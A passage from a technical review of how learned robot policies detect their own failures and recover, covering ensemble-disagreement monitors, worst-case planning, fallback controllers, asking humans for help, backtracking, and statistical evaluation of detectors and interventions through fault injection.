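The feature-distance, logpZO and RND scores also used failure data. For instance, the distance score was the distance to stored successes minus the distance to stored failures. SAFE's advantage over them on new tasks therefore cannot come from failure data alone. Action variance is not learned from the training tasks, so its performance drops very little on new ones, where it beats RND. The policies' own confidence in their actions detected failures poorly, with average scores between 48 and 62.

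The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks on a real robot arm. A laboratory can realistically collect this much data, but doing so is harder to justify if every failure might break something.

*FARM* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the internal state of a world model. It leaves the model unchanged and trains a small network (33,985 parameters) to compute a failure score from that state. The network scored 85.7 on the table's scale on held-out runs of seven simulated tasks, and it did better than 15 other detectors on tasks it had seen in training. A readout trained on the information entering the world model's predictor scored about 83, so most of the evidence of failure was available before the model had predicted anything.

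Pei and colleagues also cut all runs of a task to the same length to remove a common flaw. Failed runs often last until the time limit, so any score that adds up over time tends to be higher for failures, even if it only measures how long the run has lasted.

### Monitors based on world-model surprise

A world model can also serve as a monitor without failure data. Ward and colleagues trained one on normal runs only and compared two scores, the error of its predictions and the average standard deviation it assigned to them. In a simulated task with a T-shaped block, the standard deviation generally rose when they changed the block's colour or reduced its friction. This score comes from a single network, so it can mix randomness in the environment with the model's own ignorance, but it worked well. On two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres, they report a failure detection rate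 3.8% higher than that of the next-best learned method, with about a twentieth of the trainable parameters.

An alarm of this kind shows that something is unusual but doesn't identify the problem. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) combines prediction error with a classifier trained on known failures, such as misread instruments. The robot can then respond differently to known and new failures.

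PATCH addresses a different problem, that most visual surprises do not matter. It ignores changes caused by the robot's own arm, counts only those along the arm's planned path, and checks whether they last. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 400 recorded excerpts of robots folding towels and putting cups on a rack. Some excerpts showed clutter away from the arm's path, others a hand or towel that briefly blocked it, and others an obstacle that stayed in it.

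A detector based on whole-image features caught most of the lasting obstacles but raised many alarms about harmless clutter. A detector based on the policy's confidence in its actions raised few false alarms but missed many obstacles, because a policy can keep outputting the same actions after something has moved into the robot's path. PATCH had the highest balanced accuracy.

PATCH also avoids the problem with the corridor robot's filter, which adapted to a slow sensor drift until its innovations looked normal. Where a patch looks suspicious, PATCH stores the predicted features in memory instead of the observed ones, so a lasting obstacle does not become part of its predictions. The drawback is that a harmless but permanent change in the arm's path could keep the alarm on indefinitely, much as a gate can keep rejecting correct readings.

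### How early the alarms come

A failure detector is of limited use if it raises the alarm only after the failure has happened. Römer and colleagues measured how much of the maximum run length had passed when each detector first flagged a failure. The figure was 18% for RND alone, 25% for action-chunk entropy, 30% for FIPER, 35% for logpZO and 42% for STAC. A detector can flag failures earlier if it is allowed more false alarms, so these times should be read alongside accuracy. RND had a balanced accuracy of only 67%, compared with 78% for FIPER.

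STAC raises its alarm late partly because it adds up its scores from the start of the run. Römer and colleagues found that this improves accuracy but delays the alarm, and that it works best when failed runs last much longer than successful ones. With the T-shaped block, Agia's group reported a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC. Römer and colleagues, using settings chosen to reward early alarms, measured 71% on runs that Agia's group had published.

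Detectors trained on failures are not clearly faster. SAFE had the best trade-off between accuracy and speed in two of its four simulated comparisons and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. Some of its alarms may come before a person watching would say the run had failed. But in the real-robot failures that *SAFE* illustrates, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. A robot can still pick up a dropped towel and try again after an alarm that late, but it can't save a fragile object.

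## Making a learned agent cautious and bringing it back

When an alarm goes off about the shiny box, the robot arm has the same two options as the corridor robot. It can continue the task while allowing for errors in its model, or it can drop the task and do something simpler. The corridor robot's filter allowed for error by raising P, the variance of its estimate. A trained policy usually has no such variance to raise, but engineers can instead train an ensemble and treat each member as a possible description of the world, much as a particle filter treats each particle as a possible position.

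### Planning for the worst model

Suppose three models score two ways of lifting the box, with higher scores better.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast lift | 10 | 10 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Slow lift | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 3 |

A planner that ranks actions by their average score chooses the fast lift, and one that ranks them by their worst score chooses the slow lift. The slow lift scores 6 points lower than the fast lift if model 1 or model 2 is right and 8 points higher if model 3 is right, so it is better on average only if model 3 has more than a 43% chance of being right. The argument for the worst-case rule is that nobody knows this chance in unfamiliar conditions, and a low score may mean a crushed box. In familiar conditions the models tend to agree, so both rules usually choose the same action and the worst-case rule loses few points.

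One bad model can determine every decision under the worst-case rule. If a fourth model scored the fast lift −20 and the slow lift −30, the planner would choose the fast lift whatever the other three predicted. A softer rule averages the lowest few scores, which reduces any single model's influence.

Either way, the ensemble can only make the agent more cautious. Covariance inflation also lets the next few readings correct the robot's estimate, but the ensemble's networks don't change until somebody retrains them.

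Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, tried both rules on simulated driving and called the method robust imitative planning. Each network in their ensemble learned from recorded driving to estimate how likely an expert would be to follow a given path in a given scene. The planner then searched for the path with the highest score:

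score(path) = min over k of ln q_k(path | scene) + ln p(goal | path)

Here q_k is the estimate of network k, and the last term rewards paths that end near the destination. The averaging version replaces the minimum with a mean. The networks trained only in one simulated town, and the tests used hills, roundabouts and oddly angled turns that the town did not have. A run counted as a success if the car reached its destination without breaking a traffic rule or crashing.

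| Test | Runs | Single model | Ensemble, average | Ensemble, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 70 | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 40 | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20% | 38% | 42% |

Using an ensemble clearly helped, but the two rules differ by only two to four runs in each row, and the average did better on hills. Averaging may have worked so well because the scores are logarithms of probabilities. If one network gives a path a probability near zero, its score is extremely low and pulls down the average. If model 3 had scored the fast lift −50 instead of −5, the average would have fallen to −10 and the planner would have rejected the lift under that rule too.

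Caution could not make up for skills the networks had never learned, and even the better planner failed on more than half of the roundabout runs. Filos and colleagues assumed that the car always knew its exact position, so their method addresses unfamiliar roads but not a car that has lost track of where it is.

*Get Back Here* (2023) later addressed how to plan a return to the conditions in the training data. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) objected that approximate uncertainty estimates like these give no strong guarantee of safety. The planner also judges a path by how closely it resembles expert driving, without predicting what will happen if the car follows it.

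### Treating uncertain futures as failures

UNISafe, which Seo and colleagues built on their measure of ensemble disagreement, uses a world model to predict consequences several steps ahead. It treats any predicted future with too much ensemble disagreement as if it were an accident.

The world model learns from recorded runs, some of which end in failure. It compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state, predicts how an action will change that state, and assigns each state a safety margin, which is negative for a failure such as a collapsed stack of blocks. The software then works out which states still leave the robot a way to avoid failure. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, the rule is:

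value(state) = min(margin(state), max over actions of value(next state))

Suppose an arm is pulling a block out of a stack, and the current margin is 2. A fast pull and a slow pull both lead to a state with a margin of 1. After the fast pull, however, the stack is already tipping, and every further action ends in a collapse with a margin of −1. After the slow pull, the arm can stop indefinitely. The value is therefore −1 after the fast pull and 1 after the slow pull, so a filter based on these values blocks the fast pull before anything has fallen.

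Now suppose the training data contain no collapse of this kind, and the world model wrongly predicts that the stack will stay upright. The value after the fast pull rises to 1, and the filter lets it through. UNISafe closes this gap by redefining the margin:

margin = min(failure margin, κ × (ε − u))

Here u is the ensemble's disagreement about the step that leads to the state, ε is the largest disagreement that counts as familiar, and κ sets the scale. With κ = 1, ε = 0.5 and u = 1.5, the imagined upright stack gets a margin of −1, so the filter blocks the fast pull again.

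Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by finding the 95th percentile of disagreement within each held-out run, then applying conformal calibration to those values. Using each run's maximum is simpler, but a few noisy steps raised the threshold so much that unfamiliar transitions were classified as familiar. For the robot-arm tasks, the ensemble consists of five small networks separate from the world model, because training several copies of the world model was unstable and took a lot of computation.

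Nobody can list every latent state, so a reinforcement-learning algorithm approximates the values by practising inside the world model. It also learns a backup policy that chooses the safest action it can find. When the robot is running, the software checks each action the normal policy proposes. The backup policy takes over if the disagreement is above ε or the predicted value is close to zero. This works like the Simplex architecture, except that training produces both the monitor and the trusted controller. If the backup action is itself too uncertain, the robot should stop and call a person.

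In a simulated driving task, the car had to stay out of zones that none of its 1,000 training runs had entered. With the calibrated threshold, the learned values identified 95% of unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut this to 43%, so the filter depends heavily on good calibration.

In a harder simulated task, an arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 random starting positions.

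| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, randomness counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures, but about a third of the avoided failures became timeouts, and the filter intervened in 38% of actions. The last row shows why the filter should separate ignorance from randomness. When it counted both, it prevented slightly more failures, but the arm finished fewer tasks than it did with no filter.

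Seo and colleagues also used 720 recorded runs to train UNISafe for a real arm that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had previously toppled the tower, it fell less often with UNISafe than with a filter that considered only known failures. Changing only a block's colour did not make the robot halt, because the disagreement stayed below the threshold, but larger changes to the image did.

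The method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it. If the shiny box is there from the start, every available action may be uncertain, and the arm can only stop. The conformal bound does not cover the learned values or the backup policy, so it does not make the whole system safe.

### Keeping an escape route open

UNISafe's backup policy depends on the same cameras and world model as the rest of the system. Sinha and colleagues avoid that dependence. They study vehicles that need a neural network to find their position from camera images but have other sensors, such as speed sensors, that still work when the network fails.

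The method uses model predictive control, which means planning a short way ahead, carrying out the first step and planning again. At each step the software computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same action. The fallback plan may use only the reliable sensors, and it must bring the vehicle into a recovery set, a group of states where the vehicle can stay safe without the camera. For a drone, one such state might be standing on open ground with its motors off. Because both plans share their first action, the drone can still follow the fallback plan if the alarm sounds at the next step.

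In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where landing was forbidden, such as a road. One planner kept a landing on the near side available, slowed down as it approached the strip, and crossed once it had found a fallback path to the far side. A second planner, which looked for a landing place only after the camera had failed, came down on the strip. The alarm in these drone tests was perfect, so they tested only the planning.

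Sinha and colleagues tested a realistic alarm on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft estimated its position with a network trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. The alarm used an anomaly score that rises when a second network reconstructs the camera image badly, and it triggered a fallback of braking to a stop. In 20 demonstration runs without the fallback, the aircraft left the runway every time after rain began.

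They calibrated the alarm on recorded faults, so their conformal bound limits missed faults instead of false alarms. If the engineers choose a risk δ and have n runs that contain a fault, the chance that the alarm comes too late is at most:

δ + 1 / (n + 1)

With 19 such runs, the second term alone is 5%. A change in conditions weakens this bound, as it does the bound on false alarms, and engineers usually cannot calculate by how much.

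After 100 calibration runs, Sinha and colleagues tested the aircraft on 900 more in varied weather. With a total risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which it braked would have ended in failure without the fallback, so up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary. The method treats a stopped aircraft as safe, which would not be true on a runway in use. It also provides no way to return to normal operation once the fallback has begun.

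### Asking a person

A robot can avoid some mistakes it would otherwise have to undo by asking for help before it acts. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. Suppose someone tells a robot to put a bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one metal. The language model proposes several actions and gives each a confidence score. KnowNo uses conformal calibration to decide which actions are plausible enough to keep. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

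For example, the calibrated rule might keep every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the robot gives the plastic bowl 0.9 and the metal one 0.05, only the plastic bowl remains, so it acts. If it gives them 0.55 and 0.40, both remain, and it asks which bowl the person means. The trigger works only if the confidences are informative. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) points out that poor confidences make the rule keep too many options, so the robot asks too often.

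Asking a question also helps with only some kinds of uncertainty. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* describes a policy whose proposed actions all put a block in the same hole. If the person wants the block in a different hole, their answer does not give the policy the missing skill. The method therefore separates uncertainty about what the person wants from uncertainty about what the robot can do, and it can respond by training the policy further.

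Other recent work tries to improve how a robot decides when to ask for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a robot to estimate how well it would do alone and with assistance, so that it calls a person only when help is likely to be useful. *INSIGHT* (2025) reports that help requests were most reliable when a network tracked the policy's uncertainty over time. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses complete runs of a task to set the threshold for asking, because one doubtful action can affect everything that follows.

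All of this assumes that the robot can wait safely and that somebody is free to answer. During the San Francisco power cut, so many Waymo cars requested help at once that a backlog formed.

### Getting a robot arm to try again

After a robot arm makes a mistake, its software can try to return it to a situation that the policy can handle. Santhanam and colleagues use three responses, starting with the least disruptive. When the features of a camera image lie too far from those of normal runs, the arm pauses for four or five seconds, in case a person's hand is blocking the view. If the alarm persists, the arm moves about 2 cm, which may be enough to change the image. If that also fails, the arm returns to a starting position like those from which the policy has succeeded and begins again.

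*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) describes a method that makes the arm retrace its path. A small network like the SAFE detector estimates the probability that the run will fail. When the estimate exceeds a high threshold, such as 97%, the software suspends the policy and plays the arm's recent movements in reverse. The arm retreats either for a fixed number of steps or until the estimate drops below a second threshold. The unchanged policy then tries again. The software allows up to three retreats per run.

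The software records the movements the arm actually made. A command to push against a table may have produced no movement, so reversing it would take the arm somewhere new. The software also replays the gripper's commands, so the gripper reopens when the arm retreats past the point where it grasped something. Objects the arm has knocked over stay where they fell.

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to repair the scene as well. A vision-language model compares recent images with the initial ones and decides whether something has gone wrong. If so, it names a repair, such as pushing down a ring that has caught on the tip of a peg, and a separate recovery policy carries it out. The vision-language model then checks whether the scene is ready for another attempt. If no learned repair applies or the repair fails, a person takes over and demonstrates one.

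The table compares success rates with and without recovery. The Backtrack results come from ten long simulated tasks. The Recova row compares the same retrained task policy with and without recovery skills.

| Method and test | Runs per condition | Without | With | What it puts back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, move, reset: reach a door handle | 20 | 0% | 75% | Arm |
| Pause, move, reset: put a toy apple in a bowl | 25 | 48% | 60% | Arm |
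| Backtrack: SmolVLA policy | 2,500 | 61.0% | 68.4% | Arm and gripper |
| Backtrack: π0-FAST policy | 2,500 | 85.3% | 92.4% | Arm and gripper |
| Backtrack: π0.5 policy | 2,500 | 94.7% | 96.3% | Arm and gripper |
| Recova: four tasks on real arms | 80 | 77.5% | 87.5% | Arm and some objects |

Santhanam and colleagues deliberately disturbed every run in the comparison, for instance by covering the camera or moving the arm off course, which is why the door-handle policy never succeeded alone. The gain with the bowl is three runs out of 25 and could be chance. Across both tasks, pausing worked in 6 of 85 attempts, the small movement in 5 of 76, and the reset in 16 of 71. These counts don't prove that resetting is the better response, because the reset always came last, and in the bowl task the experimenters removed each disturbance after five to eight seconds, so the problem had often gone away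 by the time the robot tried a reset. Many of the attempts also followed false alarms caused by blurred images.

Backtrack has the strongest statistical evidence, though only in simulation. Extra time does not explain its gains, because the policies without it had the same doubled time limit. But its benefit was generally smaller on easier tasks, where there were fewer failures to rescue. Landeg and Tambe give a simple formula for the change in the success rate:

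change = c × F − b × S

F and S are the policy's original failure and success rates, c is the share of failures that retreating turns into successes, and b is the share of successes that retreating turns into failures. On one set of tasks, π0.5 already succeeded 99.2% of the time. Turning 1% of those successes into failures would lower the success rate by more than preventing every failure would raise it.

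Long retreats hurt π0.5's performance on the long tasks. When the software triggered a retreat at an estimated failure probability of 90% and let it run for up to 150 steps, success fell from 94.7% to 92.8%. With the same trigger but retreats of only 50 steps, success rose to 95.6%. Landeg and Tambe suggest that the long retreats may have used up too much of the available time.

The failure predictor also needs a lot of training data. The one for SmolVLA learned from 20,000 simulated runs, of which 3,464 failed. At a minute per run, a real arm would need about two weeks of continuous operation to complete that many.

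Recova can deal with problems that retreating alone does not solve, such as a pencil jammed across the rim of its box. Its recovery skills added eight successes in 80 real-world runs, with the largest gains in stacking rings and packing pencils, where one misplaced object blocks every later step. In simulation, programs written by a coding agent took over when a MolmoAct2 policy stalled or ran out of time. Success on six sets of altered tasks averaged 78.8%, compared with a published 33.5% for a MolmoAct2 policy without these programs. Some of the programs finished the task themselves, so the difference is not due to recovery alone.

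Recova's repairs still have to be physically possible. An arm can stand a fallen tile upright or slide a detached tray back into its sleeve, but none of these methods can restore a broken glass. The robot has to stop or ask before taking an irreversible action.

### Rescuing one run or changing the model

Pausing, resetting and backtracking don't change the policy's weights, so if the shiny box slips again tomorrow, the arm will probably make the same mistake and need the same rescue. Adapting the model is meant to prevent the next failure, and it can have a much larger effect. The 77.5% in Recova's row is the result of retraining on data from the real robots. Before that, the task policy succeeded in only 23.8% of runs.

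Filos and colleagues tested online adaptation, in which the model changes during operation. When their networks disagreed too much about a path, the software handed control to an expert driver, here the simulator's autopilot, and then updated the networks with the expert's path. Success on the hardest tests rose with the number of expert demonstrations. They warn that the method needs many examples and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys older skills. For example, a car that has just learned roundabouts might get worse at ordinary junctions.

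Liu and colleagues update their policies more slowly. They keep both of Recova's policies fixed while the robots collect a batch of runs, then retrain them. The task policy trains on successful runs and human demonstrations of the task, and the recovery policy trains on demonstrated or verified repairs. They leave failed attempts out of the training data. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight runs in the first round and none of seven in the fourth, which is encouraging, though the numbers are small.

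This sorting depends on correct labels. Suppose the recovery policy makes 100 attempts and 80 of them repair the scene. If the vision-language model approves those 80 and also five of the 20 failures, then five of the 85 examples it adds to the training data teach the policy to leave the scene broken. The next version may make those mistakes more often, and if the vision-language model consistently misses this kind of failure, it will approve them again.

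Corrupted sensor data are a harder risk to detect, because adapting to them can remove the prediction error that signals the fault. Suppose grease on a camera lens hides one corner of the workspace. At first, the world model's prediction error rises. If the software keeps training the model on those images, the model learns to predict the smear and the error falls back to normal, but the arm still cannot detect a cup in that corner. The corridor robot's filter adapted to its drifting sensor in the same way.

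As with the filter, engineers should check whether the sensor is at fault before they change the model. If a second camera shows that the scene has not changed, somebody should clean the lens instead of retraining the model. If retraining is justified, engineers can do it away from the robot, test the new version on old and new tasks, and set its alarm threshold again, since the scores will have shifted. They can also keep a frozen copy of the old model running as a monitor, so that the smear still triggers an alarm after the new model has adapted to it.

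## Testing whether detection and recovery work

Engineers who add an alarm and a fallback to a robot need to know whether the robot does better with them. Testing the alarm alone isn't enough, because a correct alarm may come too late or trigger a fallback that makes things worse.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Missed failures | Share of real failures with no alarm before a set deadline |
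| False alarms | Number per hour of normal operation |
| Delay before the alarm | Time from the start of the fault |
| Time to a safe state | Time from the start of the fault until the robot has, for example, stopped or landed |
| Success of the fallback | Share of triggered fallbacks that reach the safe state |
| Harm from needless intervention | Runs spoiled, objects dropped or roads blocked when nothing was wrong |

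Aviation already has exact terms for some of these. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an article in the European Space Agency's online encyclopedia of satellite navigation, defines the time to alert as the longest permitted delay between the position error leaving its tolerance and the alarm. If the limit is six seconds, an alarm after eight seconds counts as a miss. False alarms reduce continuity, which Navipedia's *Continuity* (2011) defines as the probability that a system working at the start of an operation will keep working until the end. Such figures need a stated period. *Integrity Risk Under Temporal Correlation for Horizontal ARAIM* explains that civil aviation sets its integrity requirements per hour or per 150-second approach.

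A detector's score should reflect both accuracy and delay, because a detector that waits until the end of a run can be very accurate and one that flags every run at the first step has no delay, yet neither is useful. Römer and colleagues therefore score each caught failure as 1 minus the fraction of the maximum run time that had passed when the detector flagged it. Their detector, FIPER, scores 0.65 on this scale, compared with 0.78 when delay is ignored.

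In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three measures of a monitor's effect on the whole system. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work the monitor prevents. Safety gain can be negative, because rejecting a correct output is sometimes dangerous.

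In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to a network that finds the runway in landing images. The network made an error in 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images. Three monitors checked the aircraft's position and attitude, the general look of the image, and the network's internal signals. Together they cut undetected errors to 10.5% of images, but they also rejected 31.1% of all images needlessly, so only about a quarter of their rejections were correct. Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use.

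### Why an accurate detector may not help

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 runs would fail. A detector catches 91 of them and also raises an alarm in 10% of the 900 good runs, which makes 90 false alarms. Only 91 of the 181 alarms, about half, are correct.

At one setting, FIPER caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. The table shows how the share of correct alarms depends on the false-alarm rate and on how often the robot fails, assuming the detector catches 91% of failures.

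| Runs that would fail | Good runs flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 35% | 22% | 3.5 |
| 1% | 10% | 8% | 10.9 |
| 1% | 1% | 48% | 1.1 |

Call the share of correct alarms q. Let r be the rescue rate, the share of correctly flagged runs that the intervention turns into successes, and h the spoiling rate, the share of falsely flagged runs that it turns into failures. The intervention increases the number of successes only if:

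q × r > (1 − q) × h

With q at 22%, an intervention that rescues half of the failing runs has to spoil fewer than about 14% of the good runs it interrupts. Pausing to ask a person spoils very few runs, so it can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. The formula gives a rescue and a spoiled run equal weight. If a failure would break the robot and a spoiled run wastes only a minute, engineers should multiply each side by how serious its outcome is.

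A more sensitive alarm can make a robot less successful. Landeg and Tambe tested their failure predictor for the π0.5 policy on 2,772 recorded runs, 135 of which had failed. Lowering the alarm threshold from 99% to 90% raised the share of failures caught from 80% to 96% and the false-alarm rate from 2.0% to 6.1%. These rates mean that the share of alarms that were correct fell from 67% to 45%. With the lower threshold and long retreats, the policy succeeded less often than with no recovery.

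In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss in language-model agents. A small model predicted whether the agent would fail, and the software then either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The predictor rated a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one 94% of the time. Yet on questions that require combining several facts, undoing actions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%, while another agent's did not change.

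A third agent got 57% right when left alone, 51% when the predictor decided when to interrupt it, and 49% when it was interrupted equally often but at random steps. So most of the harm came from the interruptions themselves. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent had been about to succeed.

Vasudev and colleagues use a condition equivalent to Landeg and Tambe's formula for the change in success, with p for the share of tasks the agent fails when left alone, r for the share of those failures that the system rescues, and d for the share of successes that it spoils:

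p > d / (r + d)

These rates cover every task, with or without an alarm, so they already include the detector's mistakes. In a 50-task pilot on simulated household chores, the agent failed about 89% of the time. The system rescued 12% of failures and spoiled 56% of successes, which put the threshold at 82%, just below the agent's failure rate, and predicted a small benefit. In the full test of 202 tasks, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points. The spoiling rate was a rough estimate, since an 11% success rate gives only five or six successes in 50 tasks.

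### A learned corrector against a simple retreat

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, ran an unusually careful test of recovery on four simulated tasks, using the robot policy π0.5 with its weights frozen. A monitor raised an alarm if the arm was barely moving after a time limit. A small network, the corrector, then controlled the arm for 40 steps and returned control to the policy. Its only input was the joint angles, and it was trained on rescues by a planner with access to the simulator's exact state.

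The policy picks its actions partly at random. Three runs of the same scene without the corrector gave different outcomes in 39 to 60% of scenes, depending on the task. So when a run fails without the corrector and another succeeds with it, a second try without it might have succeeded too. Sheng and colleagues therefore ran each scene with the corrector, without it, and once more without it as a placebo. They repeated this three times for each of 324 scenes per task, which gave 972 pairs of runs per task and 3,888 in all.

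| Task | Success without corrector | Change with corrector, in points (95% interval) | Failures rescued: corrector / plain re-run | Successes spoiled: corrector / plain re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 54.0% | +13.5 (9.4 to 17.7) | 63.5% / 43.2% | 29.1% / 36.8% |
| Turn a QR code | 60.8% | +0.6 (−2.9 to 4.2) | 40.7% / 43.3% | 25.2% / 27.9% |
| Place an object to the left of another | 38.3% | +2.3 (−1.0 to 5.6) | 22.5% / 20.8% | 30.4% / 33.6% |
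| Place an object to the right of another | 34.0% | −0.8 (−4.3 to 2.5) | 21.5% / 21.5% | 44.2% / 41.8% |

The corrector clearly helped on the hammer task and had no detectable effect on the other three. Even on the hammer task, about two thirds of the failed runs it appeared to fix would have succeeded if repeated without it.

Their break-even formula is the same one again, with b for the success rate without the corrector, ρ for the share of failures rescued and β for the share of successes spoiled:

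change in success = ρ × (1 − b) − β × b

The change is positive if ρ/β is greater than b/(1 − b). For the hammer, ρ/β is 2.18 and the break-even value is 1.17. For the QR code, the two are almost equal, at 1.61 and 1.55. The condition with q assumes that each run would have ended in one definite way without the intervention. The condition with ρ/β also works when outcomes are random, and it correctly gives no net change for a plain re-run. With the hammer, a plain re-run turns 19.9% of all runs from failure into success and the same share from success into failure.

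Sheng and colleagues then replaced the corrector with a script that moved the arm back to its joint angles from 120 steps earlier. On the hammer task, the script improved success by 14.9 points with the same monitor and by 15.3 points with a plain timer. They detected no difference between the script and the corrector, but the results did not consistently meet the standard they had set in advance for calling the two equivalent. Pausing the arm changed success by less than two points, so extra time alone does not explain the gain. The script did not detectably help on the other tasks either, and on the task of placing an object to the left, it seemed to turn more successes into failures than a plain re-run did.

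Running the pairs together was essential because the success rate without intervention varied by 14.5 points over eleven launches of identical code on the same hammer scenes. That variation was larger than the corrector's effect, so an engineer comparing success rates from different weeks could easily have missed the benefit or seen one that wasn't there.

The placebo also suggests a strong alternative, which is for the robot to recognise its failure at the end of a run, reset the scene and start again. This would gain about 19.9 points on the hammer task. The study covers only one policy, in simulation, but it sets a reasonable standard for learned recovery systems. They should at least do better than a retreat and, where possible, a full retry.

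### Injecting faults

Real faults may be too rare to test with, so engineers cause them deliberately, a method called fault injection. They can carry a robot to another room without giving its software the new location, freeze a sensor's output or add a growing bias to it, cover a camera, or move an object in the scene. Because they know when the fault began, they can measure exactly how long the alarm takes to go off.

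Faults that seem similar can have very different effects. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) made a simulated arm's wrist camera send either a black image or the same old image repeatedly. With the fault present from the start, π0.5 behaved as follows.

| Result | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 21.3% | 0% |
| Arm displaced another object by more than 2 cm | 5.3% | 42.7% |
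| Contact force stayed above 100 N for several steps | 0% | 36.0% |
| A joint exceeded its speed limit | 0% | 38.0% |

Success rates alone would not show most of this difference in danger. The timing of the freeze also matters, since the policy still succeeded 69.3% of the time when the image froze only after the gripper had closed. A frozen image is hard to detect from the arm's behaviour at first, because for about 20 steps the policy's movement commands point in almost exactly the same direction as normal ones.

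Successful runs can also be unsafe. With the scene camera blacked out, the policy controlling a real arm put a block in a bowl in nine of ten trials, but in two of those nine the robot touched something it should not have.

In *ForkCast*, Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) injected two faults into simulated runs, hiding the target object in some and making it slip in others. Their software uses a world model to predict how far the task would progress if the policy continued, the camera moved, or the arm replanned its grasp, and then takes the best option. Across both faults, success rose from 13.3% to 30.0%, compared with 21.7% for the best result from always using the same repair. No single repair was best under both faults, so testing only one fault could have led an engineer to choose the wrong repair.

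### Testing the fallback from where it will start

A fallback usually starts late, when the robot is already in an awkward position. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated arm for a set number of steps and then released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed the task, even though the arm worked normally again. A recovery test that starts with the robot in a good position will therefore overestimate how well it recovers.

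Jo and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the commands put the arm in very different states than locking a joint did, so noise is a poor substitute for the physical fault, even though it is easy to add.

Engineers should test the fallback by injecting a fault, waiting for the real detector to raise the alarm, and starting the fallback from that state with the fault still present. For a drone's landing mode, this means testing at full speed, in wind, and with the bad position estimate that triggered it. In simulation, engineers can save the state at the moment of the alarm and replay from it many times, with and without the fallback. They should do the same after false alarms, when the fallback interrupts a healthy robot.

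They also have to test with the actual settings and surroundings, which the Hitomi and HAKUTO-R teams did not adequately do.

### What a test without failures can show

If a detector misses a fraction p of faults, the chance that it misses none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A detector that catches all of 300 injected faults may therefore miss up to 1% of faults. Sheng and colleagues' monitor missed none of 208 failures, which gives an upper bound of 1.4% on its miss rate. They report 2% because they used a stricter two-sided interval.

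This method alone cannot show that a risk is very low. To show that a landing system fails in fewer than one in ten million approaches of 150 seconds, engineers would need 30 million approaches without a failure, or about 143 years of continuous flying. Fault injection reduces the amount of testing needed. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours and the detector misses at most 1% of such faults, an undetected fault occurs at most once in 100,000 hours. This holds only if the injected faults resemble real ones and the assumed fault rate is correct.

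The trials must also be independent. Engineers can learn little about an eleventh room from three hundred runs in ten rooms, and strictly speaking, they must restart the count after a software update.

### A short checklist

- Did the testers compare the whole robot with and without recovery on the same scenes, and include plain re-runs?
- How many alarms per hour are false, and what share of all alarms is correct at the failure rate expected in use?
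- Does the system do better than stopping, retreating or simply trying again?
- Which faults did the testers inject, and at which moments in the task?
- Did the fallback start from the state in which the real alarm left the robot, with the fault still present?
- How long did it take to reach a safe state, and what did the robot hit, drop or block on the way?
- How many independent trials were there, and what failure rate do they still allow?

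## Where the comparison between lost robots and learned agents fails

A lost robot usually has a map that covers its true position, sensors whose errors engineers have measured, and a destination that a person has set. A learned agent may have none of these. The comparison fails in six ways, although robots have milder versions of several of these problems.

### Strange inputs that look familiar

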